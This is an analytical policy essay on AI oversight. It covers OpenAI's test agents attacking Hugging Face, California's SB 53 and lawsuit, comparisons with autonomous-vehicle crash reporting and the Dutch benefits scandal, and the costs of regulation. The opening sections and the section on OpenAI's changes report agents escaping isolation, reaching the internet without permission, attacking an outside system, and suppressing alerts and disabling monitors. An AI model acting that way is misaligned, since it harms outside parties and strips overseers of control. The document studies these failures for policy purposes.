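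OpenAI was relying mainly on isolation, which failed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the models without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems by more than a hundredfold.

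OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were.

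Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was partly true, because an alert on 19 July had led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. But according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face during that investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

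### The reporting gap

Under SB 53, a loss of control is generally reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill before signing SB 53.

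The gap matters because SB 53 relies heavily on information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was probably among the most informative events of the law's first year, yet the law left OpenAI to decide what to tell the state about it. European law did better in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be.

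In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert suggested that such rules could also hold back competitors with less money to spend on compliance. A duty to monitor would still fix a real weakness in SB 53, because developers can only report the incidents they detect.

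### The lawsuit

State prosecutors used older laws. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. Alabama sent a subpoena in August and California on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate an inquiry into several developers.

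California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its experiments while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

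No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a longer statement, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

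If the figures are right, an investigator with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor or below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI broke the law by not disclosing them. The state's case depends partly on whether the company's public assurances were misleading.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and the state's other demands are more serious. It wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and it is seeking a court order to stop them, which could directly require better safeguards.

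### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI made many changes before the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, stronger isolation and much wider monitoring. If the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

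In the autumn, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. In October, OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models in training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the whole arrangement as defence in depth. According to a Japanese news report, the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

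| Announced in 2026 | Technical changes | Organisational changes | Legal pressure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Stricter controls on research systems | Regular briefings for the safety and security committee | No announced investigation |
| 18 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Training pause, duty to pause after unresolved alerts | Before the 15 states' letter |
| 26 August | Training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible | Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Alabama's subpoena |
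| 28 September | None | Guidelines for documenting safety | California's investigation |
| 23 October | No internet access during frontier training | None | California's subpoena |
| 18 November | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Safeguards set out for each stage from research to release | California's lawsuit, two days earlier |

The lawsuit cannot have caused the changes of July and August, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. SB 53 probably didn't cause them either, since the state did not think the law required a report. In August, OpenAI attributed the changes to the attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Some of the changes might therefore have happened without the attack.

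The effect of the attack is hard to separate from the effect of publicity, because Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The best available comparison is with OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings. In late May and June, the company kept testing despite evidence of misbehaving agents, but there was no known outside victim and no press coverage. After the outage in early July, it made limited repairs and resumed testing. After the attack became public, it paused training and accepted large costs. This suggests that harm to an outsider, or the attention it brought, influenced the company more than its own alerts did. But the July attack was also much more serious than anything OpenAI had understood from the warnings, which alone could explain the difference.

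Legal pressure could have contributed to the changes in October and November, but more incidents had also come to light by then.

Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that losses of control have become less frequent. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But its researchers improved those monitors using what they learned from the attack, so success on this case is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure. According to Boone's description of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

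### Crash reports and Cruise

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order covers driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a person remains responsible, and driverless systems, such as Waymo's taxis. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash. In June 2025, NHTSA extended this to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes.

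The reporting trigger is much simpler than SB 53's. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the software was to blame. This gives a company less room to decide that its own failure need not be reported.

A company can still leave facts out of its report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was intended as a safety measure, but it depended on the software identifying the crash correctly.

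Cruise learned of the dragging almost immediately. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems probably kept them from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The company's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

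The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the complete video. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

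Cruise's chief executive resigned that month. The company later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also licenses taxis. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the cost of losing the permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

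Cruise's engineers had the car's data, so they could find the fault without a regulator and would probably have fixed the software anyway. The permit system added the power to take the cars off the road before anyone had proved that the fix worked. California has no comparable power over frontier models under SB 53, which relies on fines.

### Whether reporting led to fixes

Other recalls are better evidence of whether information about crashes leads to technical changes. These recalls were usually software updates, which many of the cars received without a trip to a garage.

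| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2023 | About 2 million | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | Federal investigation that began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Software misjudged the movement of a towed pickup truck | Two taxis hit the same truck within minutes |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Software gave too little weight to the risk of hitting poles | A taxi hit a telephone pole |
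| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Taxis hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Federal investigation that drew partly on crash reports |
| Waymo, December 2025 | About 3,000 | Taxis passed stopped school buses | Video in the news and cameras on school buses |

Reporting seems to have helped in the case of the gates and chains. A single collision with a chain might look like bad luck, but a regulator that receives many reports can spot a pattern and ask the company to explain it. Waymo finished updating its taxis in November 2024, about six months before it filed the recall, so the recall recorded a fix the company had already made. The investigation had been open since May 2024 and could have sped up the fix, but there is no way to know how long Waymo would have taken without the investigation.

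Passing a school bus while children are getting off is dangerous even if the taxi hits nobody, but a crash-reporting rule does not cover it. A school district in Austin, Texas, found many of these violations through cameras on its buses. SB 53's injury threshold can similarly exclude dangerous behavior that injures nobody.

A recall also does not prove that the new software works. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In Austin, the school district recorded more violations after Waymo updated its software, and federal crash investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026. In both cases, people could check the fix because they kept collecting data after the company announced it.

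The crash reports can't show whether automated driving became safer overall. Companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive, and a company with twice as many crashes as another may be safer if its vehicles drive five times as far. A company can also have fewer known crashes because it collects less data. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data about crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, while only about 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags.

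### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

OpenAI could change its model, and Waymo its fleet, soon after a failure. The Dutch tax authority had years to correct its treatment of parents who received childcare benefits, but it kept demanding large repayments from people who had done nothing wrong or made small mistakes.

Part of the problem was software much like the welfare office's fraud program. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to select applications for closer checks. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An employee then reviewed the selected file, but the system did not show the employee why the score was high. Experiments have found that roughly this form of human oversight is weak.

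A better model would have prevented only some of the harm. As the authority applied the rules, parents who could not document part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid a €500 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The authority also accused groups of parents of fraud because of the childcare agency they used, without relying on the model. The consequences for families included debt, bankruptcy and broken relationships.

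Parents and their lawyers discovered the injustice case by case. Officials told some parents who challenged a decision that they could not see the information the algorithm had used. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of a group of a few hundred families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept investigating, and the full scale of the scandal emerged over the next three years.

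Accountability failed at first even though the country had working courts. The highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until October 2019, so parents could appeal and still lose. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Redress has been expensive and slow. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but many waited years for a full settlement. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The fine moved money from one part of the state to another, so it was mainly a public judgement. Compensation could not undo the worst effects. Authorities had taken more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although people dispute how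 often the repayment demands were the cause.

The scandal led the tax authority to stop using the model, the government to open a public register of algorithms, and the data protection authority to set up a department to coordinate oversight of algorithms. A register might help a journalist or lawyer find a harmful system sooner, but a listed system can still discriminate. The families would have benefited most if someone with the power to stop collections had acted on the 2017 warnings.

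### What incident records add

Three cases cannot show how often outsiders discover AI failures or how often companies respond. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for broader patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They selected 480 incidents, dated 2020 to 2026, from 1,365 records, excluding deliberate misuse, scams and copyright disputes. They then searched the reports for words suggesting that a company had monitored its system, reported the problem or withdrawn the product.

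Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases exposed 456 of the incidents (95%), while internal monitoring caught only 24. In 57.5% of incidents, the company recalled, suspended or removed a system, but mostly after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. Only 9.4% of the records contained evidence of continuous monitoring. This pattern fits the Dutch scandal and partly fits the OpenAI case, in which the company's own alert came after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

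The 95% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of all AI failures that outsiders find. Suppose companies find 800 of 1,000 failures themselves and only ten of those become public, while outsiders find the other 200 and publicise 190. Outsiders would have found 95% of the 200 public cases but only 20% of all the failures. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

They judged that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU AI Act's standard for monitoring a product after sale, compared with 5.3% of the other incidents. They say internal monitoring may be the most effective step a company could take, but warn that well-run companies may be more likely both to monitor and to comply.

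The method of detection was one of the two criteria they used to judge whether a company had met the monitoring standard, so an incident that a company found through monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. The gap does not show that monitoring improved companies' responses or prevented harm.

The word searches can also miss steps that a company took. A newspaper, for example, may describe a wrongful arrest without mentioning that the software company kept logs or warned a regulator. The researchers found no sign of a required monitoring system in 77.1% of incidents and classed these as non-compliant with the AI Act, although the companies could not have been breaking the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect. The figure is better read as a measure of how often public reports don't mention monitoring.

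Case reports and incident databases also overrepresent failures. If an auditor persuades a developer to fix a fault before release, there may be no victim, lawsuit or news story. Studying only disasters can therefore make oversight look less useful than it is. It can also have the opposite effect, because people tend to credit whichever investigation came before a fix, even when engineers were already working on the fix.

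Regulators could reduce both biases by collecting confidential reports of near misses along with the number of tests or miles driven. They could then record when engineers first knew of each fault, when an outsider first asked about it and when the fix went live. If companies that faced outside questions fixed similar faults sooner than other companies did, and the faults then recurred less often, that would be stronger evidence for accountability than the order of events in a few famous failures.

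## Evidence on the costs of the rules

Audits, incident reports and human reviewers all cost money, and so would the better records that could show whether they work. Critics of AI regulation think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. At its strongest, their case is that compliance is expensive, and because much of the expense is the same for every company, it hurts small ones most and protects large ones from competition. They add that patients and customers wait longer for useful products, that staff who could be making a system safer fill in forms about it, and that attackers or rivals may learn something useful from the forms. They also argue that nobody has shown that the public gets enough safety in return.

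How well this argument works depends on the law. SB 53 requires documents from a few very large developers, whereas the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply to a ten-person firm that sells recruitment software.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which concerns the Act as the European Commission first proposed it in 2021. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank.

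The €31 billion is based on a 17% figure from a study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The figure was meant only for high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total, and only for companies that were not already meeting any of the Act's requirements. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But the list covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides who gets a place.

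Scaling the €31 billion down shows how much depends on these assumptions.

| Share of AI spending that bears the 17% | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| All of it | €31 billion |
| 35% | About €11 billion |
| 10% | About €3 billion |
| 10%, if companies already do half the work | About €1.5 billion |

CEPS was right that the headline figure was far too high for the law as proposed. But CEPS acknowledged that its own 10% figure was also an assumption, and Mueller pointed out that regulators could add to the high-risk list.

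A Commission official also argued that companies have to make their systems accurate and robust anyway, or nobody would buy them. Mueller replied that this would undermine the need for the law. Defenders of any rule face this dilemma, because a rule that companies already follow adds little expense but also changes little. Defenders can answer that companies differ. Suppose nine vendors in ten already test their hiring software for bias. A duty to test costs those nine little more than the paperwork, and most of the expense falls on the tenth, whose untested product is the reason for the rule.

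Later estimates vary as widely as the first ones. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission puts the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports that the industry association expects the Act to cost companies about €3.3 billion a year. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, even under the strictest version then being considered. The Future Society used its estimate to argue for stricter rules, so each side has produced figures that support its own position. All of these are forecasts, because the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

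None of these figures applies to SB 53 or New York's similar law, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If a developer needed 20 full-time staff to comply, at $500,000 each a year, the $10 million cost would be 2% of annual revenue for a company just over SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Even if compliance took several times as many staff, the largest developers could easily afford the cost.

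### Who feels the cost most

The expensive requirement in the AI Act for small firms is a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, or up to about €401,000 in the first year.

| Company's annual revenue | First-year cost as a share of revenue |
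|---|---|
| €2 million | 20% |
| €10 million | 4% |
| €500 million | 0.08% |

CEPS noted that a company pays to set up a quality system only once and can use it for later products. The Commission official said it would be "truly exceptional" for a small firm to have to start from scratch, since most already have such systems under product safety law. Mueller replied that this only helps companies already in the market. He has a point, because a firm without a quality system is likely to be new.

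The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites' use of suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. So a rule that applies to everyone can favour large companies, at least for a while.

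Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers above the revenue threshold, and the original FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A badly drawn exemption can cover fewer companies over time. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, criticized a draft bill by Anthropic on these grounds. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier AI, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing power gets cheaper, so more companies can afford a fixed number of operations every year. If the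 price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now would cost $5 million in six years. Adding a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, mostly solves the problem.

Exemptions also leave gaps. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of most safeguards.

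### Products that arrive late or never

Two other studies of the GDPR are the best evidence that European rules can discourage new products. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to American companies, the number of deals EU companies made each week fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%.

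The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. The comparison can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves one deal from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two regions grows by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. But American companies with European customers also had to comply, which would make the measured effect too small.

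*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. The paper's economic model of the market implied that users' benefit from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

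That last figure depends on the model's assumptions about how useful the missing apps would have been. The fall in new apps is more direct evidence, but most apps were available in Europe, so there was no obvious comparison group unaffected by the law. The researchers also did not put a value on privacy. Some of the apps that disappeared may have made their money from data that users would not knowingly have shared, in which case removing them was partly the purpose of the law.

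Almost every company with European customers handles personal data, so the GDPR applies to far more firms than most AI laws do. Its costs are therefore a better guide to the costs of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which apply to many small vendors, than to those of SB 53.

Delaying a good product can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new program for reading scans would save 10 lives a month, but one such program in ten has a hidden fault that would kill 200 people before anyone noticed. An outside review that always found the fault would save an average of 20 lives per program. A one-month review would be worth doing, since the delay would lead to about 10 deaths, but a three-month delay would lead to about 30 and do more harm than good. Critics of slow approvals are therefore often right even when the approval itself is useful, and hiring more reviewers may be a better remedy than abolishing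 the review.

### Effort spent on paperwork

A developer operating in Europe, California, New York and Illinois could have to report the same serious incident to four authorities, under different definitions and with deadlines ranging from one to 15 days. Some of the people writing those reports would also be trying to contain the incident. European companies complain of similar overlap. Digital Watch counts nearly 40 new EU technology regulations in six years, and makers of medical devices and industrial machinery say that existing safety rules already cover many of their AI systems.

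The evidence is less clear on whether complying with the rules reduces technical safety work. In interviews, practitioners have said both that documentation can become a box-ticking exercise and that regulation helps safety staff win budgets. The effect depends largely on who does the paperwork. If a company has 50 safety engineers and assigns five of them to compliance, it loses a tenth of its safety engineering effort. If it hires five lawyers instead, it spends more money but keeps all 50 engineers on safety work. A study could measure the effect by comparing safety teams' time sheets before and after a law took effect.

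Removing a transparency rule can shift work from AI vendors to their customers. McLaughlin argues in *If AI transparency rules weaken, enterprise tech teams will inherit the risk* that companies using an AI system then have to find out for themselves whether it is reliable. McLaughlin works for a vendor that sells supposedly more explainable AI, but the arithmetic supports the argument. If a vendor could document its product for 100 customers in 500 hours, but instead documents nothing and each customer spends 50 hours on tests, the total rises from 500 hours to 5,000. Customers without the expertise will also test badly.

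### What disclosure gives away

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect private data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but defenders and anyone hoping to improve it now know that it exists. VandeHei and Allen report that cryptographers formed an emergency review group. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades after this disclosure and a similar one by OpenAI.

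Disclosure helps defenders most when they can act on it quickly. Encryption experts can replace a flawed standard, though it takes years. If a developer published the exact wording that gets past its filter, attackers could use it the same day, and the developer might not have a fix. But the public does not need that wording. A hospital choosing between two models would learn enough from the share of attacks that succeed, and a regulator could see the rest in confidence. The same arrangement can protect trade secrets.

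This objection is therefore a good reason to limit public disclosure, but a weak reason to withhold information from a regulator. A company can still cite security to hide something embarrassing, and the regulator has to guard its files well, because a collection of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target.

### An unproven benefit

Critics have good grounds for saying that nobody has shown that SB 53 or the AI Act has made AI safer. The best evidence for audits and inspections comes from factories and other workplaces, and human oversight has often done poorly in experiments. The Commission told Tech Monitor that its rules would also encourage companies to use AI by increasing public trust, but Mueller replied that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI back.

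The evidence on costs has similar gaps, however. It consists of forecasts, mostly from organisations with a position to defend, and studies of a different law. Someone who demands a trial before accepting that audits reduce AI risk should also be cautious about the €31 billion estimate. How much proof to ask for depends partly on how bad the harm could be. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks called the current fears "a panic". If he is right, even a cheap rule may not be worth having. But waiting for proof could do much more harm than complying if the experts who put the chance of various AI catastrophes within five years above 10% are anywhere near right.

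Many safety campaigners agree with the critics that disclosure achieves little, but they see this as a reason to strengthen the rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

Most critics still want companies to be held accountable. Mueller favoured holding operators responsible for the results of their algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Liability avoids much of the paperwork and delay, but it suits self-driving cars much better than benefits software or frontier models. Europe will soon have both approaches, since its strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026.

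### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required safety measures as well as documents. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Penalties for the worst violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a training run that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

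Many technology companies and investors argued that the bill would damage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, but his main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report emphasised transparency.

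SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. The main change from the vetoed bill was that it required much less. It kept a written safety plan but dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the power to stop a release. It did not fix the problem Newsom had identified, because it also selects models by the computing power used in training. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

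Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But SB 1047's duties started before training, so they could have applied to an unreleased model, and its duty of reasonable care would have given the state a direct way to challenge the agents' weak isolation. SB 53, by contrast, did not require OpenAI to report the escape.

### Anthropic's change of position

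Anthropic supported SB 53. In July 2025, it had proposed national transparency rules as an interim step while companies, governments and researchers developed safety standards and better tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He accepted much of the over-regulation argument, agreeing that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most serious dangers. He argued that disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later.

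By June 2026, Amodei thought this evidence had arrived, particularly on cyberattacks. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He still worried about over-regulation in areas that AI might speed up, such as medicine, where approving a drug typically takes seven or eight years.

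In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates thought it much weaker than Amodei's essay. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that auditors could certify themselves and that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The bill would also have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws. He also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law, as quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

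Amodei went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
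- Evaluators based inside each company would have roughly the access that employees have.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successor.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that big labs can afford the fixed costs, especially if they have a single family of models, but that companies building many small custom models cannot. His criticism would be strongest if the rules applied to those custom models, whereas Amodei's principles are about frontier AI. But "frontier" needs a definition, and the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's own draft shows how a definition could expand to include smaller competitors.

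A large company can gain from rules that are too expensive for its rivals, as Sacks fears. It can also gain from rules too weak to constrain it, which is the kind of capture Hashim describes when criticizing the October draft. Lawmakers can check for both without guessing at Anthropic's motives, by asking who would have to comply and whether the government could in practice stop a dangerous model.

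### The European delay

The EU has responded to complaints about cost by giving companies more time. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 extended the deadline for high-risk systems such as hiring and benefits software by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk duties now start in August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule in August 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the revision simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations and bans additional harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent.

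Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". A company that expected to spend €40,000 on a system will still have to spend it, but later.

Delay can also harm the people the rules are meant to protect. In the welfare office example, the crude software sends investigators to 800 more honest households a year than a better version would. If the Act would have made the vendor supply the better version, the 16-month delay postpones a bill of perhaps €40,000 but leads to about 1,070 more investigations of honest households. If the vendor would only have produced better paperwork, the delay does not harm these households.

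### Congress and the state laws

American technology companies have also complained about having to follow different rules in different states. Congress has tried several times to override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

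Later proposals offered federal rules in return for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act that followed in July would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote.

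The proposals before Congress in early December 2026 are stricter. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
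| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
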